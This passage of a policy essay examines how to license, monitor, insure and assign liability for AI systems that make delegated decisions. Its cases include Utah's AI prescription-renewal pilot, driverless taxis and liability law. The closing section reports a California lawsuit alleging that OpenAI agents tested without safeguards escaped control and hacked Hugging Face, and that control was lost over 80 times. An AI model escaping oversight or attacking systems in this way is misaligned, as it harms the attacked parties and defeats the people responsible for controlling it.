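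The move from full review to later review matters most for patients, because a doctor can no longer stop a wrong renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. Under partial review, doctors are also less likely to detect errors. Suppose the software renews 2,000 prescriptions a month and doctors check 5% of them, or 100. If 1% of all renewals are wrong, the sample has a 63% chance of including at least one. If 0.1% are wrong, the chance is about 10%. Doctors would probably find more errors by checking extra cases among patients whose health has changed.

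A licence also needs criteria for moving to the next stage. Utah's agreement names benchmarks for each stage, including how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no passing scores. One benchmark is the share of eligible requests that the software approves, so a program that approved everything would score perfectly. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) promises that each stage must demonstrate safety before the next begins. But without passing scores set in advance, officials who want the trial to continue can decide afterwards that the results are good enough.

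Suppose the state would tolerate one harmful renewal in 1,000. It would need to see 3,000 renewals without a harmful one before ending full review of the software. At five minutes each, the reviews would take a doctor 250 hours, or only about six weeks of full-time work. Finding enough patients would be harder. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 renewals between January and September, and at that pace 3,000 would take nearly four years. The state could keep full review for longer or tolerate a higher rate of harm, but it should say which it has chosen.

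The rules for moving a system back to an earlier stage should also be numerical. Suppose doctors check 1,000 renewals in stage 2, and the state will restore full review if they find four harmful ones. A system that harms one patient in 1,000 would trigger this only about 2% of the time, while one that harms five in 1,000 would trigger it almost three-quarters of the time. The state should restore full review immediately after a single death or serious injury, since a false alarm would take up little more than some doctors' time.

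The final step is to set an expiry date. Utah's agreement lasts 12 months from signing and can be extended once by up to 12 more, and either side can end it at any time for any reason. Patients could not use the service until January, so without an extension the trial would produce less than ten months of use. It would be better to count the 12 months from the first patient's use. An expiry date is useful because the company has to return with evidence and ask for more time, whereas under a permanent licence the regulator has to find grounds for stopping.

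### What Utah has found

In the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. The software referred the remaining 28% of cases to doctors, who thought 31% of these referrals were too cautious. When the first doctor asked for more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare.

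The 97% figure is generous because one doctor's approval outweighs another's doubt. But a doctor's request for a blood test doesn't show that the renewal would do harm. In a fairer comparison, from slides the state prepared for its medical board (State of Utah, *Healthcare AI*), doctors agreed with the software about as often as they agreed with each other. Even so, the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each case on information the software had gathered. If that information was incomplete, two doctors could agree and both be wrong.

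Nonalgorithmic cites researchers who raised this problem in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They found no evidence in the public materials that the software can see a patient's laboratory results or doctors' notes, although some of the listed medicines, such as the thyroid drug levothyroxine, need blood tests for safe use. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state considered whether to make access to health records a condition of the trial. The changes listed in its slides to the board include improved requirements for records, outside validation of the company's data, and the removal of one drug from the list. Removing one drug is a good example of reducing a system's authority without stopping the trial.

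By the end of September the service had received 2,317 requests. Nonalgorithmic reports that in 13 of the reviewed renewals, both doctors disagreed with the AI and raised safety concerns. If those 13 were among the fewer than 600 renewals that the AI completed, the rate of such objections was above 2%. The objections don't prove that any patient would have been harmed, but they contradict the clean record that the 1.2% limit assumes.

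Doctronic has reported no adverse events. About three months into the trial, the state's status page, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, also recorded no serious safety incidents, though outside testers had found weaknesses that a malicious user might exploit. These are results for the software and the doctors together, because in stage 1 a doctor had to authorise every renewal. The renewals that doctors held back are a better measure of what the software would have done alone. The office had no robust evidence of benefits, since it had left most of the measurements of benefit for later stages. To find out whether patients benefit, it could randomly assign willing patients to the software or to an ordinary renewal, then compare how many run out of medicine or need hospital treatment.

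The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after it was made, and in April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the trial. Officials refused, saying that a doctor was reviewing every renewal. That was a reasonable answer for stage 1, but it will no longer apply once the software works alone. In July, Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon, and that the programme's five-member board of AI specialists included no doctors. The state says that several medical professionals reviewed the plan before launch, and it has since formed a joint working group with the medical board. The trial was still in stage 1 in August.

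### Letting the evidence set the level of authority

Three stages are a coarse scale. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a policy that can adjust an AI's authority each time new evidence arrives. It combines the AI's recommendation with one from a method that the organisation has already validated:

action = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

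The weight α runs from 0, where the organisation ignores the AI, to 1, where it follows the AI completely. Suppose an AI recommends that an investment fund hold 80% of its money in shares, and the established method recommends 40%. With α at 0.25, the fund holds 50%.

Dixon treats the choice of α as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model for a series of decisions when nobody can see the true state directly. At each step, the policy uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of current conditions, then sets α based on that estimate, the AI's past reliability, and how uncertain and consequential the decision is. The AI's stated confidence is a separate input, so that a system can't gain authority merely by expressing more certainty.

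A simple example, which is not Dixon's, shows how such updating works. Suppose a regulator thinks a prescription system is equally likely to be good, with one error in 1,000 renewals, or poor, with one in 100. After 250 renewals without an error, Bayes' rule raises the chance that it is good to about 91%. If the next renewal is wrong, the chance falls to 49%, slightly below where it started, because a poor system is ten times as likely to make that error. A regulator who widened the system's authority after the 250 correct renewals should therefore be ready to withdraw the added authority just as quickly.

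Dixon compared the policy with five simpler ones in simulations, and also tested the approach by replaying historical market data. The simpler policies included a fixed level of authority, a confidence threshold, and a policy modelled on American bank regulators' guidance for managing risky models. Dixon's policy scored highest when the AI was fragile, improving or good. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler policy that moved quickly back towards the reference method scored highest.

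Dixon's policy is designed to maximise that score, a measure of "governance utility", so its success is less surprising than it sounds. Its investment performance was only competitive with the others. The method also assumes that a validated alternative exists, that feedback arrives in time to be useful, and that someone can mix the two recommendations. Mixing is possible for a fund, which can hold an intermediate amount of shares, but not for a pharmacy deciding whether to renew a prescription. A health service could instead use α as the share of cases that the software decides alone. Benefits decisions are harder to fit into the model because their errors emerge slowly, and the simulations and market data provide little evidence about such decisions.

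### Reports, updates and live supervision

Regulators should keep collecting evidence after they approve a system. Doctronic must send Utah monthly reports on approvals, refusals and complaints, and must report any harm it becomes aware of. But a patient who falls ill after a renewal may go straight to hospital and never tell the company, so the state also needs reports from hospitals and pharmacists. Utah also exempted the software from the usual duty to keep a medical record for each patient and make it available. Doctronic's proposal promises a log of every decision, but the state should not relax record-keeping in a trial meant to produce evidence.

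Reports also need to identify which version of the software was running. Doctronic's proposal includes feeding clinical outcomes back into the AI's training, but the agreement has no rule that an update restarts the count of reviewed patients. In principle, the company could qualify for release from full review with one version and then run a different version without that review.

American medical device law offers a way to handle this. Since late 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what result counts as a pass, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but other significant changes still need one.

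Such a plan would suit Doctronic's wish to make its software less cautious. One founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. At the rates in the five-month results, 1,000 requests would lead to 280 referrals, of which doctors would consider about 87 unnecessary and 193 justified. If a new version approved all 87 but also 5% of the justified referrals, about 10 patients who needed a doctor's attention would no longer get it. A plan approved in advance could cap that number and require a test on stored cases before release. Such a plan would work less well for a change of underlying language model, which may alter behaviour that nobody thought to test.

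Reed and colleagues argue that when banks' AI acts autonomously, supervisors can no longer manage risk effectively by examining failures afterwards, and that regulation should become active instead of reactive. Under live supervision, a bank might send the FCA hourly counts of blocked payments and of blocks that staff later reversed. The regulator could then notice a sudden rise at several banks that share a supplier, a pattern that no single bank would see. The FCA already runs a voluntary scheme, AI Live Testing, in which selected firms try out AI in real markets with its support.

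Live supervision requires the regulator to have staff who can interpret the data as fast as it arrives. A bank whose agent goes wrong may argue that the regulator was watching and did not object, so the rules should state that receiving data does not mean approving what it shows. They should also specify which readings require the regulator to act, or the data may go unread, as 97 emails did at Knight Capital.

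### Suspension and recall

California already licenses driverless cars in stages, with separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and carrying the public. In August 2023 a state commission allowed Cruise, owned by General Motors, to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. About a week later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked the company to halve its fleet while officials investigated. Cruise agreed, so the state reduced the system's authority without ending the service.

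On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, but the software had not detected that she was underneath the car.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its technology and said officials had not initially seen footage of the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the whole video but had connection problems, and that nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a crash. Federal regulators later fined the company $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of crash reports. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business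 in December 2024.

The suspension shows that a regulator can withdraw permission from a prominent company within weeks. It also shows how much a staged licence depends on the company being honest with the regulator, because for several days the company knew more about the crash than the officials who had to judge it. A better rule would give the regulator automatic access to the vehicle's recordings after any injury, so that a failed video connection could not delay officials in learning what happened.

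Recalls are less drastic. In December 2025 Waymo announced a recall of about 3,000 cars because some had driven past school buses that had stopped for children. The remedy was a software update, so the taxis stayed in service. An update can reach a whole fleet far faster than garages could repair it, but it also puts a less tested version on every car at once. The school district in Austin reported further violations after Waymo updated its software. A regulator should therefore treat a recall as open until the company shows, in the conditions where the fault occurred, that the new version has fixed it.

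### The risks of learning from use

The pedestrian in San Francisco had not agreed to take part in a trial, whereas Utah's patients consent and can ask for a doctor. A regulator can make trials less unfair by starting with volunteers and reversible decisions, and by guaranteeing compensation.

Using volunteers makes a trial fairer but less informative, because people who choose to renew a prescription online may be healthier, or more comfortable with computers, than those who don't. Software that works for them may still fail for a confused patient with eight medicines. A later stage therefore has to include such patients deliberately, with full review for them even if other patients no longer need it.

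Trials also miss harms that are rare or that appear only at scale. An error that affects one patient in 10,000 has about a 12% chance of appearing even once among Utah's first 1,250. A small trial can't show what would happen if an update failed in every pharmacy on the same morning, either. Longer trials help detect rare harms, but harms that appear only at scale require limits on how quickly a company can expand and how many copies it can update at once. Nobody could justify testing weapons on civilians to fill the gaps that a test range leaves.

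A trial may be hard to end, even when the contract makes it legally easy, because patients get used to the service, the company hires staff, and officials defend the project in public. Doctronic already describes repeat use as "off the charts". TechTarget reports that the Stanford health-law scholar Michelle Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes a tool after its adoption without as much scrutiny as it first received.

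The range of decisions can widen in the same way. In October 2026 Utah added three pilots, covering first-time acne prescriptions, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). Six months earlier, officials had reassured the medical board that Doctronic's software could not start new prescriptions. The acne service belongs to another company, Nolla Health, and has its own three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). Those reviews are a real safeguard, but the state's slides mention about 40 further proposals, and each will be easier to approve if officials treat earlier trials as successes before the results are in.

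Regulators can make withdrawal easier by planning for it at the start. Utah could require Doctronic to keep enough doctors available to take over every open request within a day, and to rehearse the handover before stage 2. A benefits agency could keep its experienced officials until the trial ends and count the delayed savings as a cost of the trial.

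## Making someone answer and pay for harm

Limits and staged trials make harm smaller and rarer, but some people will still suffer it. Liability law determines who compensates them. It also affects how much care firms take, because those that expect to pay for injuries have a financial reason to prevent them.

### Harm that nobody foresaw

Most accident claims depend on negligence. The injured person has to show that someone took less care than a reasonable person would have, and that this caused the injury. Reasonable people guard only against harm they can foresee, so the less predictable a machine is, the harder it is to prove that its owner was careless.

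Two old cases show how much room this leaves for argument. In 1951 a ship leaked furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and the oil caught fire during welding at a wharf. The Privy Council, which heard the final appeal, ruled that the ship's operators did not have to pay for the fire because they could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. Two years after that ruling, the House of Lords heard the case of an eight-year-old boy who had knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole, causing an explosion. Nobody would have predicted the explosion, but the boy won because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps within reach of children.

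The result depends on how broadly a judge describes the harm. If an agent renews the wrong drug through a chain of steps that no engineer imagined, the patient's lawyer will say that wrong prescriptions are a familiar danger, and the company's lawyer will emphasize how unexpected the steps were. The patient has the better argument under the second case. She must still identify a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken, and nobody can design a specific safeguard against an unknown fault. General safeguards are easier to identify. A court could find a firm careless for giving an agent no spending limit or off switch, whatever went wrong afterwards.

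Proof is another obstacle, because the company holds most of the evidence. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, the American legal scholar Gabriel Weil identifies two main gaps in current US law. It requires provable negligence, and it tightly limits punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss. Weil considers this description of the law fairly uncontroversial but his remedies much more controversial.

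### Rules that do not require carelessness

Three other kinds of rule shift more of the cost of unforeseen failures to firms.

| Rule | What must be shown | If nobody could have foreseen the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Carelessness caused the harm | Usually no payment, unless the kind of harm was foreseeable |
| Strict liability | The activity caused the harm | The firm pays, though some versions still require a foreseeable kind of harm |
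| Product liability | A defect caused the harm | The maker usually pays, but may escape if science could not have revealed the defect |
| Duty to achieve an outcome | The firm did not achieve it | The firm has failed, apart from any listed exceptions |

Strict liability traditionally applies to activities that stay dangerous however carefully people carry them out. In Noema, Weil compares developing frontier AI to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite. Strict liability also makes firms consider how much of an activity to do. Under negligence law, a taxi company that drives faultlessly would pay nothing for injuries caused by sending empty cars around the city all night. Strict liability would make it pay for those injuries, so it would take into account the expected harm from every extra mile.

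Applying strict liability only to machines can penalise the safer option. Suppose human taxi drivers injure four people per million miles, two of them through provable carelessness, while driverless taxis injure three. The driverless company would pay for three injuries and the company with human drivers for two, even though the driverless taxis hurt fewer people. Lawmakers can avoid this by applying the same rule to humans and machines.

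Product liability requires a defect, which is hard to define for software that learns. Pagallo (2017) pointed out in *From Automation to Autonomous Systems* that the 1985 European directive left unclear whether learning or an update could create a defect. The directive also left unclear who should pay when a system worked properly on bad data, since it did not treat data suppliers as producers. Expected mistakes also make a defect hard to define. If a maker truthfully advertises one wrong prescription renewal in 10,000, a patient injured by that error was injured by a product that performed as described.

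A legal duty to achieve an outcome avoids arguments over whether a machine was defective. British banks, for example, must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, whether or not they were careless. Legislators could similarly require a benefits agency to pay the correct amount by a fixed date. A regulator can enforce such a duty before anyone has suffered a loss large enough to justify a lawsuit. The duty works best when the outcome is easy to check and regulators don't weaken the requirement in practice.

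### Pagallo's circle

Pagallo warns that strict liability can create a vicious circle. The more effective the rule is, the less firms test their systems in the open. Without tests, there is too little data on how often things go wrong and what the damage costs, so insurers cannot set premiums. New arrangements for compensating victims may depend on insurance, and firms that cannot buy it have even less reason to test. Pagallo's example of this deadlock is the Italian civil aviation authority's extremely detailed drone rules.

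One reply is that strict liability still lets a firm run any trial whose expected benefit to the firm exceeds the damages it would expect to pay. This is more convincing for Waymo, whose parent Alphabet could pay for many crashes, than for a start-up that one lawsuit would close. Firms will also skip some useful trials because much of what the trials reveal benefits competitors and the public.

Insurers can cover a system without knowing its exact odds of failure. If experts' estimates of its yearly chance of failure range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and a failure would use up the policy's $10 million limit, the expected yearly payout is between $10,000 and $100,000. An insurer can charge a premium near the top of that range, require the firm to report failures, and lower the premium as evidence accumulates. The limit also caps the insurer's losses from failures nobody foresaw, but victims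 may not be compensated for harm above it.

There is some historical support for Pagallo's view. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper, notes that in the 1980s American makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment, as well as doctors and day-care providers, struggled to afford insurance or could not get it. The paper attributes this to the immense uncertainty that the liability system had created. Economists have also blamed falling interest rates, which cut the income insurers earned by investing premiums. Either way, the episode is stronger evidence against unpredictable liability than against strict liability, since a clear rule that the firm always pays can be easier for insurers to price than a jury's view of what was reasonable.

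Weakening liability would leave the data missing and shift the cost of that ignorance from firms to victims. The special testing zones that Pagallo himself suggests can supply the data without shifting that cost, provided the government relaxes only the rules on permission and still guarantees compensation to anyone injured in a trial.

### When the firm cannot pay

Even the strictest rule loses its force when the harm exceeds what the firm owns. Economists call such a firm "judgment-proof".

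Consider a system with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm. On average, it costs society

0.001 × $1,000,000,000 = $1,000,000 a year

A company worth $100 million can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is

0.001 × $100,000,000 = $100,000 a year

If a precaution costing $200,000 a year would remove the risk, society would gain a net $800,000 a year. But the company would save only $100,000 a year, so it skips the precaution. Only a company worth more than about $200 million would pay for it.

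The economist Steven Shavell expressed this more generally, in a formula that appears in Kovac (2021), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards*. Let x be spending on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, h the harm and y the firm's assets. Society wants the lowest value of

x + p(x) × h

but when y is smaller than h, the firm minimises

x + p(x) × y

The firm therefore spends too little on precautions. Suppose the firm in the example can spend any amount on them, and each $100,000 cuts the remaining risk by 63%. The best amount for society would be about $230,000, which would reduce the risk to 1 in 10,000. A company worth $500 million would spend about $160,000, and one worth $100 million would spend nothing.

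Software makes it more likely that a company will cause more harm than it can pay for, because a tiny company can serve a huge number of people. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes early-stage firms that sell automated legal help to thousands of users but whose assets might cover only a fraction of the damage from a systematic error. Many also limit their liability in their terms of service. The paper adds that liability alone can make other providers too cautious when a technology is uncertain, so a rule that deters poor firms too little may still deter rich ones too much.

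Making the AI itself legally responsible, as the European Parliament suggested exploring in 2017, would worsen the problem, because a machine owns nothing unless someone gives it assets. Kovac recommends keeping AI within existing legal categories and relying mainly on safety rules that apply before harm occurs.

### Compulsory insurance and compensation funds

Insurance replaces a rare, ruinous loss with a regular premium. If the law required the $100 million company to carry $1 billion of cover, a fair premium would be about $1 million a year without the precaution and close to nothing with it, so the company would buy the precaution for $200,000. The law has to require the cover because, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out, a firm gains nothing by insuring against losses it would never have to pay.

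Less cover might be enough to change the company's behaviour. With a compulsory policy of $300 million, taking the precaution would lower the premium by about $300,000, which is still more than the precaution costs. But if the disaster happened anyway, the victims would receive at most $400 million of the $1 billion they had lost.

All of this requires the insurer to check whether the company has taken the precaution. An insurer that cannot check will charge every company the same, and a fully insured company then has even less reason to be careful than an uninsured one. *Acting with AI* (2026) therefore argues that insurance determines who pays but not who is responsible, and that firms should still have to show that they verified their systems' constraints. The Italian scholar Landini considers liability insurance a necessary complement to liability rules, partly because nobody may be able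 to trace harm from full automation to a particular person.

Evidence from the oil and gas industry suggests that such a requirement can work. Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), which *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites, examined what happened when Texas made producers post bonds or insurance. About 6% of producers left the market at once, mostly small firms that tended to have poor environmental records, and pollution fell sharply. But insurers don't have decades of data about a new AI agent, as they did about oil wells, and an inspector can't see whether an agent is safe the way they can see whether a well has been sealed properly.

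A compensation fund pays victims without determining who was to blame. Since 1988 an American fund has compensated people injured by common vaccines, using a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents. Victims don't have to prove negligence, and the fund helped to keep manufacturers in the market after the insurance crisis. Such funds compensate victims well but do little to encourage care. If ten companies like the one in the example shared the cost of a fund equally, each would pay $1 million a year. A company that removed its own risk would cut the total from $10 million to $9 million, but its share would fall by only $100,000, so it would again skip the $200,000 precaution.

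The operator of each American nuclear reactor has to buy $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. Operators therefore have a reason to watch one another's safety. A similar pool of AI developers would have few members, and its members might all suffer the same failure at once.

### What insurers cover in 2026

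Most businesses that use AI have relied on ordinary insurance policies that neither mention nor exclude it. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard wording for many American insurers, has offered them optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. The broadest clause removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, while a narrower one removes cover only for harms such as defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors' liability or professional mistakes. A firm may therefore lose its cover for harm involving AI at its next renewal, even if its use of AI has not changed.

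Other insurers sell cover made for AI. *Acting with AI* notes that the reinsurer Munich Re and its American subsidiary HSB introduced AI liability products in 2026. The start-up Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy in 2025 that pays when an AI tool performs much worse than it did at the outset. It might pay, for example, if the share of a chatbot's answers that were correct fell from 95% to 85%. Someone has to measure the tool's reliability before such a policy starts and again after a loss, so the policy could give firms a reason to keep the records that regulators want.

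Ordinary insurance policies may still cover a lot of the harm that agents cause. *Acting with AI* proposes that product liability insurance cover faulty agents, that professional liability insurance cover bad advice, and that special AI clauses cover only harm from an agent's gradual drift. A firm that wants to use an agent should ask which of its policies covers each kind of failure, since two insurers can each decide that the other is responsible.

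Insurers worry more about correlated failures than about a single expensive accident. In 2025 an executive at the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an AI error that caused thousands of losses at once. Suppose 10,000 clients each have a $1 million policy and a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of claiming. Their insurer can expect to pay about $10 million a year, and if the clients' failures are independent it will rarely pay more than $20 million. If the clients all rely on one model that fails everywhere at once, the bill is $10 billion, which few insurers could survive. A government that makes insurance compulsory may therefore have to cover the largest losses itself, and should charge firms for doing so.

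### Damages for near misses

Some harms are too large for any insurer or fund to cover. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most of the expected harm from advanced AI lies in catastrophes after which compensation would not be feasible. Weil would therefore make developers pay for that risk before a catastrophe happens. When a system causes a smaller harm that could have been much worse, a court would add punitive damages that reflect the catastrophe the developer risked.

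The $100 million company can show how this would work. It ignores $900 million of the possible harm because it could never pay it, which amounts to $900,000 a year on average. Now assume that the same fault also causes a minor incident about once in 50 years. To make the company bear the missing cost, the court would have to charge

$900,000 ÷ 0.02 = $45,000,000

for each minor incident. The company could pay that, and its total expected cost would rise to the full $1 million. It would then buy the $200,000 precaution, as long as the precaution prevented both the incidents and the disaster.

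The scheme fails when a company can prevent the minor incidents without reducing the larger risk. A $50,000 patch that did this would save the company $900,000 a year and leave the public in as much danger as before, with fewer warnings. Weil accepts this and would make the award depend heavily on how closely a particular minor harm is tied to the larger risk. He also concedes that the method would work poorly if warning incidents were rare. If they happened only once in 1,000 years, the award would have to be $900 million, which the company could not pay.

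Companies would also have a strong reason to hide near misses. If courts learned of only half of them, each award would have to double to $90 million, so the scheme depends on a duty to report incidents and on penalties for concealing them. Judges or juries would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that had never happened. American courts may not be free to impose such awards, because the Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the victim's loss. A $45 million award for an incident that did $1 million of damage would far exceed that ratio.

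Weil's talk *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* combines near-miss damages with strict liability and insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) defends this approach against Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil's central argument is that liability directly addresses the problem of developers imposing risks on others without paying for them.

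In 1984, Shavell proposed a useful way to choose between liability and safety rules. Liability works better when firms understand their risks better than officials do, because it lets them choose the cheapest precautions. Safety rules work better when firms could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. A large taxi company fits the first description fairly well. A small developer of a powerful agent fits both, so it needs safety rules as well as liability, even though officials will sometimes choose the wrong rules. Safety rules also have the advantage for fraud filters, because customers seldom sue over a blocked payment.

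### Europe's new product liability law

The EU's revised product liability directive applies to products that go on sale from 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and loss of private data. Free software developed outside any commercial activity is exempt.

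The directive resolves some of the doubts Pagallo raised. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer can no longer escape liability by showing that a defect appeared later if the defect came from an update under the manufacturer's control or from the lack of a security update. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and will presume a defect if a company refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, an injured person may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, was likely.

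Victims can still bear the loss when a harm was unforeseeable. The maker avoids liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a country has removed this defence. The test is what anyone could have discovered, so a company's own ignorance is no excuse. Lawyers will probably argue over whether general knowledge that language models misbehave makes a particular failure discoverable.

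The directive also leaves out several harms that delegated decisions cause. A pedestrian injured by a driverless taxi or a patient injured by a wrong prescription could claim under it. But it does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so someone whose card payment failed or whose benefits claim was wrongly refused by software could not. A separate proposal would have made it easier to prove fault in other AI cases, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. People whose losses the directive excludes must rely on national negligence law, data protection law, or an appeal against the decision.

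### Blaming the machine

Organisations sometimes argue that they are not responsible because no human made the decision. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this defence in the benefits scandal. It fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for how it had used applicants' nationality, and another €3.7 million in 2022 over a secret list of suspected fraudsters. The defence also failed politically. The government had already resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and it promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. But taxpayers paid both the fines and the compensation, so fines alone will not make a public agency careful, and ministers' fear of losing office may do more.

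Air Canada also lost with a similar argument in 2024. Its chatbot had wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to compensate him.

Since January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute that the AI caused the harm, that anyone could have foreseen it, or that they were the only party at fault. A claimant who relies on negligence must therefore still show that the harm was foreseeable.

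British regulators have taken the same approach using existing law. On 30 October 2026 the DRCF, a forum through which the four regulators for competition, financial services, data protection and communications cooperate, published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). This joint statement sets out how current rules apply to personal AI agents. On 16 November the DRCF (2026) wrote to ministers about what it expects of firms that sell such agents. When Meta launched its Muse agent in Britain eight days later, the competition regulator, CMA (2026), said that the same consumer protection rules apply to agents as to any other product. Firms must not mislead customers or leave out key information, and their terms must be fair.

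Regulators admit that existing law has limits. *AI agents* (Neely, 2026) reports that Britain's data protection regulator said in October that agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". But the regulator also acknowledged that current ways of training large models are technically hard to reconcile with data protection law, and it asked for evidence to help it write a code on agents. In the United States, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, liability under consumer protection law extends to what a company's agents do, but criminal hacking laws may not reach that far.

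Contracts raise a different problem, because an agent can make a bad deal without injuring anyone. The usual rule treats the agent as a tool, so its owner is bound by whatever it agrees to. Pagallo would let the owner cancel if the other side must have known that the agent had made an obvious mistake, for instance about the price. Singapore's highest court took a narrower view in 2020, after a fault on the trading platform Quoine let a program sell cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, but the court ruled that they were binding because the programmer who wrote the seller's software had not known that the other side would be mistaken. That test suits a program that follows fixed rules, but it is harder to apply to an agent that devises its own strategy, since its programmer may never have thought about prices.

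### Risks that only the developer knows

Holding the user responsible does not ensure that the company able to prevent the harm takes care. A benefits agency may have to compensate claimants for a flaw that its supplier knew about and kept confidential. The agency then pays for harm that only the supplier could have prevented.

Contracts often make this worse by limiting the developer's liability. Suppose a developer has sold the same claims system to 50 agencies, with a flaw that will cost each of them £20,000 in compensation, or £1 million in total. The developer could repair the flaw for £300,000. But if each contract limits its liability to £5,000, it would lose only £250,000 by leaving the flaw in place, so it saves money by not repairing it. Each agency sees a small loss and may never learn that 49 others have had the same one.

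Agencies could negotiate together for a higher limit, and legislators could forbid developers to limit liability for flaws they knew about and did not disclose. A rule that covered only known flaws would give developers a reason not to look for them, so the rule should also cover flaws that ordinary testing would have revealed. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that essential gaps remain in liability for AI agents, especially for developers of the underlying models.

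The new EU directive closes part of the gap. An injured person can claim against the maker of the finished product or, if a component was defective, against the component's maker, who can be an AI developer. If both are liable, the victim can recover the full amount from either, and the two then divide the cost between them. But only individuals can claim, so an agency that has lost money must still rely on its contract.

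Under a 2018 British law, when an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to argue over who was responsible or investigate the software. The insurer has the expertise to investigate, and it handles enough claims to notice when several crashes share a cause. The same approach could extend to prescription software, because patients are no better able than crash victims to find the fault.

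Liability law offers little to civilians whom an autonomous weapon injures by mistake. American law, for example, bars suits against the government over the military's combat activities in wartime, and payments to victims' families are usually voluntary. The manufacturer is often protected too if it built the weapon to government specifications. Victims of an autonomous weapon's mistakes are therefore less likely to be compensated than victims of the other four decisions, even though these mistakes are the only ones nobody can correct.

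### California's case against OpenAI

The question of what a developer should have foreseen is now before a court. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on laws against public nuisance and unfair competition. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them.

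The complaint alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models behaved unpredictably, removed their safeguards for testing, and ran them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. As in the case of the boy and the lamp, OpenAI did not need to predict the message board or the particular target to know that agents skilled at hacking might attack someone if they got out. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later, and that the company has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The court has not ruled on these allegations.

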